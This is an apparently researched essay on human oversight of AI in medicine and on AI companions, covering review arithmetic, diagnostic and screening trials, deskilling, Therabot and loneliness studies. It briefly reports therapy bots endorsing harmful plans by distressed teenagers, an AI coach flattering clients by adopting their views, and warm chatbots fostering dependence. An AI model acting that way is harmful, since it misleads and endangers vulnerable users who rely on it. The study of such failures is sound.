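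Defenders of individual responsibility can reply that a nurse who no longer answers for a decision loses a reason to be careful with it. If the hospital takes the blame for whatever the software recommends, she may approve everything. She could also lose some influence, because a nurse who has to answer for a result has grounds to refuse a tool that nobody can explain to her. The American Nurses Association regards opaque AI as incompatible with professional accountability and holds that nurses must understand how a system produces its outputs, according to HIT Consultant (2026). But the association also expects every nurse to be AI literate, which could help a hospital blame a nurse for not understanding software that it chose.

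People outside the profession may also want clinicians to be responsible. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6,514 posts about these concerns from medical forums on Reddit. Human oversight was the most common topic, at 31.6%, and some posters asked who is accountable when AI causes a clinical error. Reddit posts are a poor sample of patients, and people who want clinicians to stay responsible may also want hospitals and developers to be responsible.

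Blaming a nurse for an error helps only if she could have prevented it. Suppose one nurse has four minutes to check an AI recommendation but approves it in two seconds, while another has 15 seconds and uses all of them. If both miss the same error, disciplining the first may teach her to check properly next time. Disciplining the second can only lead her to write defensive notes or look for another job.

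Elish thinks it is reasonable to hold people accountable, including operators, since society can't hold a machine accountable in the same way. Her position suggests extending the defenders' argument to everyone who had control. If the threat of a hearing makes a nurse careful, it should do the same for the manager who gave her 15 seconds for each check. For that to happen, the hospital has to name the manager responsible for staffing and the one who chose the software. Otherwise the vendor, the purchasing committee and the ward could each blame the others, and the nurse would still be the only person named on the form.

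## Does a human reviewer improve the result?

Ben Green argues against relying on human reviewers, and Ezekiel Emanuel argues for removing them. Both arguments depend on how well reviewers do their job, which researchers can measure. Most of the experiments involve doctors making diagnoses, so their results are less informative about care homes or call centers, but the arithmetic behind them applies to any job in which a person checks a machine.

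### Errors caught and errors introduced

Suppose a person reviews every answer an AI gives. Three numbers determine how many answers are right afterward:

- *a*, the AI's accuracy;
- *c*, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects;
- *w*, the share of the AI's right answers that the reviewer spoils.

The reviewer leaves *a*(1 − *w*) of the answers right and adds (1 − *a*)*c* by correcting errors, so the accuracy of the two together is

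*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review improves accuracy only when the reviewer corrects more answers than she spoils, which means (1 − *a*)*c* must be greater than *aw*. Here *a* is the share of answers that are right without review, *c* is the share of wrong answers she corrects, and *w* is the share of right answers she spoils.

Take 1,000 cases and a reviewer who corrects 40% of the AI's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers:

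| AI's accuracy | Right before review | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 80 | 40 | 840 |
| 92% | 920 | 32 | 46 | 906 |

The same reviewer adds 40 right answers to the weaker AI's total but takes 14 away from the stronger one's. She stops improving the result when the AI's accuracy passes *c*/(*c* + *w*), which for her is about 89%. At the 99.9% accuracy Emanuel imagines, she would have to spoil fewer than one right answer in about 2,500 to improve the result.

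In practice, *c* and *w* vary with the reviewer and the quality of the AI. Both are zero for a reviewer who approves everything, so the hospital pays for her time and gets the same result as it would from the AI alone. Both may be high for a reviewer who distrusts the AI. People tend to override an AI less as it improves, so a reviewer of a very good AI may have little effect, good or bad.

The formula also counts every error equally, but patients wouldn't. In the second row of the table, the reviewer corrects 32 errors and introduces 46. If the 32 would have been missed cancers and the 46 are needless repeat scans, most people would want the review. If one missed cancer is as bad as ten needless scans, she prevents as much harm as 320 needless scans would cause and introduces only 46. Her review reduces total harm if the errors she corrects are on average more than about 1.44 times as harmful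 as those she introduces. But a doctor who dismisses correct warnings introduces missed cancers, so her review may do harm overall even if it increases the number of right answers.

*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* shows how the answer can depend on these weights. In this model of a screening program, AI alone missed 85 cancers, the fewest of any strategy, and produced the largest gain in health. It also raised 4,097 false alarms and increased costs. Using AI to assist people was the best value for money. Someone who cares only about missed cancers would choose AI alone, but a hospital with too few staff to investigate the false alarms might not.

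### People better than the AI, and people worse than it

Researchers in medical informatics long assumed that a person and a computer together do better than either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 article in the journal *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, calls this the field's "fundamental theorem" and notes that recent results contradict it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known challenge to the assumption that a human reviewer improves the result. It pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scales, it converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse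 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so this is mostly evidence about people who can overrule an AI.

The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54).

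One pair of tasks shows this clearly because the researchers kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same. The AI was right 73% of the time both at classifying pictures of birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. On the hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with help, which was worse than accepting every answer the AI gave. They had changed more of its answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves over the machine.

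If that is right, it is a problem for hospitals, which have the most reason to adopt an AI when it is better than their staff. But the participants in the experiments included students and online workers as well as doctors, and the results varied widely. The experiments also don't capture a reviewer's main advantage outside the laboratory, which is that she may know something that isn't in the record.

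The studies in that analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Almost none of the 420 papers they used were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). However, only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone, which anyone deciding whether to keep a reviewer needs to know.

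AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this second analysis, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, so it may contain undetected mistakes. Results also differed widely from study to study (I² values were above 90%), so the average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital.

### Doctors with a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 study in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The doctors listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

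This trial was a poor test of human review, though people often cite it to show that doctors make AI perform worse. The doctors had a chat window in which they could ask what they liked, rather than a finished AI answer to check, and 29 of the 50 had never used such tools or used them less than once a month. When GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers gave it instructions they had refined. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for unsupervised diagnosis, since clinicians had selected and summarized the facts in every case.

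The result also depends on the task. In a later trial with 92 doctors, GPT-4 raised their scores on patient management questions by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

Several researchers from the first trial then tried to fix how doctors and AI worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same kind of cases and scoring with 70 clinicians. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyze each case separately from the doctor, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and critique each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis first, and others had to give their own diagnosis before seeing it.

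Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% when they used conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%. Neither group of doctors working with the AI differed significantly from the AI alone, but the researchers scored only 30 of the AI's own answers, so they could have missed a difference of a few points.

This is a much better result for teamwork than the one from 2023, when doctors with GPT-4 scored 16 points below GPT-4 alone. A better way of working together nearly closed that gap without a better model. A hospital choosing between unaided doctors and doctors with AI should clearly prefer doctors with AI, but for a hospital that could use AI alone, the trial provides no evidence that adding a doctor would improve accuracy.

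The trial also showed that the AI's second opinion depends on whether it has already seen the doctor's. In a sample of cases in which the AI went first, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses only 3% of the time. When the doctor's answers were already in the conversation, the figure was 48%, even though the researchers had told the AI to disregard them. An AI that has seen the doctor's answer is therefore not an independent check on it. People are also swayed by answers they have seen, so a hospital that wants two independent opinions has to collect both before sharing either.

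Even when an AI is often wrong, a reviewer may not catch its errors. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on a trial of Prof. Valmed, a diagnostic system approved for sale in Europe. Johannes Knitza and colleagues gave 82 doctors three difficult cases of rare rheumatic disease. Doctors using the system put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for doctors without it. The system alone also scored 33.3%, so the doctors using it replaced no more wrong answers with right ones than right answers with wrong ones.

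Only about a quarter of those doctors were rheumatologists, so many were checking answers in a field they didn't know well. With the system, they finished in 94 seconds instead of 206 and were more confident. Their confidence averaged 57%, far above their accuracy. A ward manager who judged the system by its users' speed and confidence would have thought it a success.

### When the advice is wrong

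A reviewer matters most when the AI is wrong. Such errors are too rare to study in a small trial, so researchers sometimes insert them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. The doctors had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious mistakes into three of the six recommendations.

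Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The doctor's first choice was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, although this was optional, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial shows that training doesn't protect doctors from wrong advice. It doesn't show that they would have done better without AI, because every doctor in it could use the recommendations. It compared good advice with advice that was wrong half the time, which is far worse than a hospital should expect from a current system. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, doctors lost about 28 points on each. With an AI that is wrong in one case out of 20, the average loss across all cases would be about 1.4 points, and the good advice in the other 19 could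 more than make up for it. But doctors might check such a reliable system less carefully, so the loss on the cases it gets wrong could be larger.

The drop in reviewers' accuracy when the AI is wrong matters most, because a hospital that keeps a doctor in the loop to catch an AI's rare serious mistakes is relying on her to do well in those cases. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the research on doctors and AI, Sánchez (2026) describes the same weakness in people reading scans. Their accuracy fell sharply when the AI suggested the wrong answer or missed a cancer.

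Telling doctors which recommendations to check closely seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a follow-up with 72 doctors and the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is, along with a green, yellow or red light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

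The lights came from three other AI models that had rated the recommendation, so machines did much of the error-finding. Why, then, should the doctor see a recommendation that the other models rated as wrong? A hospital could hold it back automatically, or send only the disputed cases to a doctor and give her longer to think about them.

Doctors may also copy AI less in ordinary practice than in these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that questioned real patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which visits had involved the chatbot, and did little better than chance. The specialists evidently weren't pasting in its conclusions, but they may have been either thinking for themselves or ignoring the chatbot.

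### In Kenya, the AI was the reviewer

In the Kenyan trial that Sumant Ranji cites, the AI checked the people's work, not the other way around. The trial took place in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior colleague to ask, provide most of the care there.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool, AI Consult, works. The clinical officer examines the patient and types notes. Whenever she moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to a language model. A green tick means the model has found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that she can ignore. She must read a red alert, for example about an unnecessary antibiotic, before she can continue, but she still makes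 the decision.

The timing of the check mattered. Penda first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan, and it was embarrassing to take it back. The developers moved the check earlier, when she could still easily change her mind. Anyone designing a human check on an AI faces the same problem, because a correction is much harder to act on after the patient has gone home.

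That first study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who read the notes judged that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers included staff from OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial of whether patients did better with the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without the tool (2.0%).

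Those raw figures slightly favor working without AI, but the two groups weren't spread evenly across the clinics. At one busy clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and only 90 saw one with it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Plausible values ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues put the likely effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

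A large benefit would have been hard to find in these clinics, because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway. Penda also audits its staff regularly, so the AI may have had less to correct than in a typical clinic. The notes, diagnoses and treatment plans did improve, so the trial supports Ranji's point that better processes don't guarantee healthier patients, at least over 14 days.

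The trial doesn't show whether a doctor should check an AI's diagnosis, because no patient in either group had an AI make the decision and an officer check it. A trial of human review would have let the AI decide and measured what changed when an officer checked it. For these clinics, *a* in the formula now stands for the clinical officer's accuracy, *c* for the share of her errors that she corrects because of an alert, and *w* for the share of her right decisions that she changes to wrong ones because of an alert.

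The alerts do provide a smaller test of how people judge AI, because the officer had to decide whether to accept each one. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought the officer's decision was justified in just 28%. These officers seem to have rejected a lot of good advice, while reviewers in the Pakistani trial accepted too much bad advice. Both problems would reduce the benefit of leaving the final decision to a person, but they need opposite remedies, so a clinic has to find out which one it has before retraining staff.

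### Do reviewers lose the skill to review?

A reviewer who rarely works without AI may become worse at spotting its errors. In the first row of the table, she corrects 40% of the errors made by an AI that is right 80% of the time. If deskilling halves that share to 20%, she corrects 40 of every 1,000 answers and spoils another 40, so her review no longer improves overall accuracy.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas and other growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A study in Poland looked at colonoscopies done without AI, before and after clinics introduced it for routine use. Sánchez reports that experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before and 22.4% after, a drop of about a fifth.

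The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something else, such as the mix of patients or the workload, may have changed at the same time. Sánchez treats such results as a reason for further study, not proof. The finding still worried many doctors because it concerned experienced colleagues and a skill that prevents cancer.

A newer trial in Norway didn't find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more.

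| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither they nor the more experienced doctors were significantly worse afterward. But six of the 13 doctors found fewer growths in the last phase than in the first, and some did only a few procedures in the last phase. The doctors also estimated the size of the growths by eye. The trial is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

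Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing might reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether and had time to readjust. Deskilling may therefore be real but fade after doctors stop using AI.

If so, the Polish result is more relevant to most hospitals, which will keep their AI once they have it. When a cyberattack shuts it down, their doctors, like the Polish ones, will suddenly lose help they are used to. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady for three years after AI was introduced. But doctors may have improved with practice over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. None of these studies measured how well doctors catch an AI's mistakes, so they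 provide only indirect evidence about human review.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, by a team of doctors and airline safety staff (Ong, Merle and colleagues), proposes that clinicians do a minimum amount of work without AI, as pilots fly by hand in good weather. It also proposes testing clinicians regularly and running drills in which the AI fails, some without warning. Britain already tests the people who grade diabetic patients' eye scans, but most doctors never take such a test after their final exams.

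These measures cost money, and work without AI may be worse for patients. If AI helps a trainee find more growths during colonoscopies, she may miss some when she practices on patients without it. Simulators avoid this problem if they are realistic enough. Ong and colleagues also worry that trainees might never acquire the skill, and suggest keeping AI from them until they have learned the basics.

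### Reviewing only some of the cases

Now suppose the AI with 92% accuracy can flag the answers that are uncertain, and the reviewer checks only those. Of 1,000 answers, it flags 200, of which 140 are right. Of the other 800, 780 are right. The reviewer still corrects 40% of the errors she sees and spoils 5% of the right answers, so she corrects 24 errors and spoils seven right answers. The number of right answers rises from 920 to 937, whereas it fell to 906 when she reviewed all 1,000.

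She does better with the same skill because the errors are concentrated in the cases she sees, and she can't wrongly change the 780 correct answers she doesn't see. She could also spend five times as long on each case, which might help her catch more errors. But 20 errors in the confident group reach patients unchecked.

Experiments give some support to dividing a task between people and AI. In the older meta-analysis, only three experiments had assigned each a separate part in advance, and the benefit they found could have been due to chance. The 2026 update found that teams did better when they divided the labor, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the two performed better alone. But researchers may have divided the labor mostly in tasks that suited it, so this doesn't prove that dividing other tasks would help.

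The evidence that AI can decide where people's attention should go is much stronger in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In MASAI, the Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women that Topol cites, AI first gave each image a risk score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the images with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

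*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that roughly 90% of the images went to a single reader. That means about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, close to the 44% fall in workload that the trial recorded. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it.

Finding more cancers may not help if some would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. Sánchez reports that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard reading, which was enough to show that AI-supported screening was no worse. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared. The trial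 didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

In MASAI, a person read every image, and only some images got a second reading. The trial is therefore good evidence for spending less human time on low-risk cases, but not for spending none. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting the images from the benefit of marking them.

Other programs have people and AI judge every case independently. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the two radiologists and the AI together did better than conventional reading. This design avoids the copying that Everett and colleagues saw, because the radiologists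 don't know the AI's answer when they make their own judgments. But it saves no work, because both radiologists still read every mammogram and the AI adds cases to the meeting.

AI can also save time by replacing one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation, using the AI as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and raised the number of cancers found by 17.7%. A simulation can't show how radiologists would behave if they knew that the only other reader was an AI.

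No trial has compared these designs directly. Sorting the images looks like the better choice for a country short of radiologists, because it frees the most time for the cases that need it. Independent readings of every case are easier to justify where staff are plentiful and a missed cancer matters much more than a false alarm.

Some AI goes further than MASAI and works without a specialist reading the image. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people that tested software for detecting diabetic eye disease. The software correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it. The patients it clears by mistake correspond to the 20 errors in the confident group.

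The number of errors in that group depends on the software and can change with an update. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions of a mammography AI on past images. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. Under a rule like MASAI's, the share of those cancers going to a single reader would fall by half. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers.

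The boundary between the groups can also shift when the software moves to a new hospital. When the British researchers connected Google's AI to 12 working sites, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting. A hospital that stops reviewing the confident group could not notice such a shift from the cases its staff still see, but it could have someone check a random sample of the confident answers. In the example of 1,000 cases, a random sample of 200 of the 800 confident answers would contain about five errors. If the reviewer started finding 15, the hospital would know to send her more of the confident answers.

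## AI companions and assistants: what users gain, and when a person must step in

Clinics pay radiologists to check an AI's reading of a mammogram, but there is usually no professional in a conversation with an AI companion like Replika or a general assistant like ChatGPT. If a woman tells one of them that she feels worthless, oversight falls to her, her family, the company or the state, and none of them is well placed to provide it. She may be in no condition to judge the advice, and her family doesn't know what she typed. The company has the conversation on its servers but may earn more if she keeps talking. The state can only set rules in advance.

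Before a trial of chatbots, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. A rule that covers only companion apps would miss most of this use.

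### How people judge AI's empathy

People tend to find AI's replies kinder than a professional's when they don't know who wrote them. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025), the review that Topol cites, found this in 13 of 15 studies. The pooled studies all tested ChatGPT, and its advantage was 0.87 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores), or about two points on a ten-point scale. In four experiments reported in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people rated AI's replies as more compassionate than even those of trained crisis responders.

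These ratings are weaker evidence about patients than they seem, because the raters saw only typed replies and many were clinicians or students. Patients who rated replies were usually reading answers to other people's questions. In one such study, described in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, 64 patients rated ChatGPT 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians 2.70.

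Four of the 15 studies took their questions from Reddit, where doctors who volunteer a quick answer may not be trying to comfort anyone. Length may also matter. In a study of plastic surgery questions, ChatGPT's full answers beat the staff's, but when its answers were brief, the difference could have been due to chance. Part of AI's advantage may be that it writes longer answers than people have time for, and these are still worth something to a worried patient.

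People value the same reply less when they think a machine wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-generated replies to emotional situations from their own lives. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply found it more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The effect was smaller when they suspected that the person had used AI.

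Readers' suspicion of AI matters for doctors who use it to draft messages. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathetic when it was labeled as written by AI. The drop was almost the same, 0.26, when the advice was labeled as written by a human working with AI.

People who can choose tend to pick a human for empathy. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) tested this in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Daryl Cameron and Michael Inzlicht were among the psychologists who defended AI's empathy in 2024. In the studies, participants imagined a painful event, such as a father's sudden death, and then chose between two decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI". Each card carried a reply from the source marked on its deck. Across four studies, participants chose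 humans more often, but they rated AI's replies higher when they chose AI. People who picked the AI deck may already have been more open to AI, so the ratings are a poor guide to how others would have felt.

An honest label therefore removes some of the comfort, which gives a company that sells comfort a reason to make the label small.

### Therabot and the people watching it

The best evidence that a chatbot can do more than comfort people comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Researchers there recruited 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 the app and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four if they wanted.

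Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that among users of the chatbot, Therabot, average symptoms fell by 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These figures compare users with their own starting point, so they include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. The difference between users and people on the waiting list was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, depending on the condition, which is large for a mental health treatment. Users also reported a bond with Therabot similar to the one patients report with a therapist.

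The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is a weak comparison, so it can't show whether Therabot is better than a human therapist, or even than a daily message from someone kind.

Clinicians supervised all of Therabot's responses, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. About 100 people used the app and sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff acted about once for every 900 messages, or more than once for every four users. At that rate, a million users would need over 250,000 interventions.

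The trial tested a chatbot with a team ready to step in, so its results don't transfer to an app that nobody monitors. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. His colleague Nicholas Jacobson pointed out that the United States has one provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety. This shortage is the main reason to want such a chatbot, but it also means clinicians can't read every message.

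Most of the other studies in the review of safety mechanisms reported no human monitoring during treatment, though some teams checked afterward. *Safety and User Experience*, a trial of a generative version of the Woebot app, reports that a review of all the generated text found no failures of the app's technical guardrails.

Products outside trials can do much worse. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, researchers posed as troubled teenagers and proposed six bad ideas to each of ten bots. The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals. All ten opposed trying cocaine, but nine supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month. Three supported her wish to join her AI friends in eternity, perhaps without recognizing that she meant suicide. A bot that responds well to alarming words may still miss a harmful plan phrased gently.

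### Do companions make people less lonely?

How much users appear to gain from an AI companion depends heavily on what researchers compare it with. In a week-long study by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a chat and were 7.6 points lower a few minutes later, a fall of about a fifth. But loneliness also drifted down in the group that had no chatbot. The researchers suspect that the daily check-ins themselves felt caring.

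Chatting with a bot seems to ease loneliness less than texting another person. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 of the university's first-semester students. Every day, one group texted a fellow student they didn't know, another chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam eased bad moods more than the journal did, but was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness.

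Sam also expressed more empathy than the students did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that what was missing was the chance to give something back. This resembles Shannon Vallor's argument that caring benefits the carer, except that here the carer is the lonely person.

In a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday with versions of one model that ranged from cold to very friendly. Those with friendly versions ended with the same emotional health as those with cold ones, and their social health differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. People who discussed personal matters ended slightly worse off emotionally (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Almost everyone chatted regularly with some version, so the trial is better evidence about warmth than about using a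 chatbot at all.

In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 American ChatGPT users from AI assistants for two weeks or, in the comparison group, for one day. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect, and people in that group met more people in person. Some asked their family for recipes or their colleagues for ideas. If that explains the result, an assistant can make its users a little lonelier even when it doesn't act as a friend, because they ask it questions they would otherwise ask other people.

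These results call for caution because participants knew which group they were in, and the longer break came with an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for the single day. About 26% of the comparison group dropped out, compared with 14% of the group assigned the longer break. Mood and general well-being didn't change. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks later, at 0.16 standard deviations. But by then the two groups were using ChatGPT about equally, judging by participants who shared their records, so it is hard to attribute the lasting benefit to using less AI.

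Only a longer study could detect slow harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept relying on it for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with people. The study didn't assign anyone to use the app, so people may have turned to it because their lives were getting worse. The researchers adjusted for the many who dropped out, but they can't know how those people were doing.

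An AI companion's value probably depends on what it replaces, which may be a classmate for a student or the television for a housebound widow. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the Canadian trial, thinks AI companions could help people who are more isolated, such as the elderly. Her trial couldn't test that because its participants were students, who have classmates to text.

### Warmth, memory, flattery and goodbyes

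Companies' choices affect how attached their users become. Kirk and colleagues measured the effect of warmth by adjusting a model's internal activity directly, using a steering vector. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people who used the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship in future.

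In total, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. The warm versions led to about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. Moderate warmth created the most attachment, while extreme warmth put people off. In tests of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the newer ones were warmer, and the typical 2025 model was approaching that moderate level.

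Using an AI companion doesn't usually lead to dependence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks of either daily chats with a companion or daily word games, and predicted that the companion would be no more habit-forming than the games. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that among the 183 participants, the word games were more habit-forming over the next four weeks. This average result could still hide a few people who can't stop using a companion.

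Memory seems to matter less than one might expect. When Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations, the participants noticed, but the memory had little effect on their attachment and none on their health. Memory can still do harm indirectly, by making an AI flatter its users more. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that the American company Grow Therapy offers to clients between therapy sessions. When clients complained about other people, the coach increasingly adopted their view as the conversation went on. Clinicians spotted the pattern, and the company reduced how much earlier conversation the coach could use.

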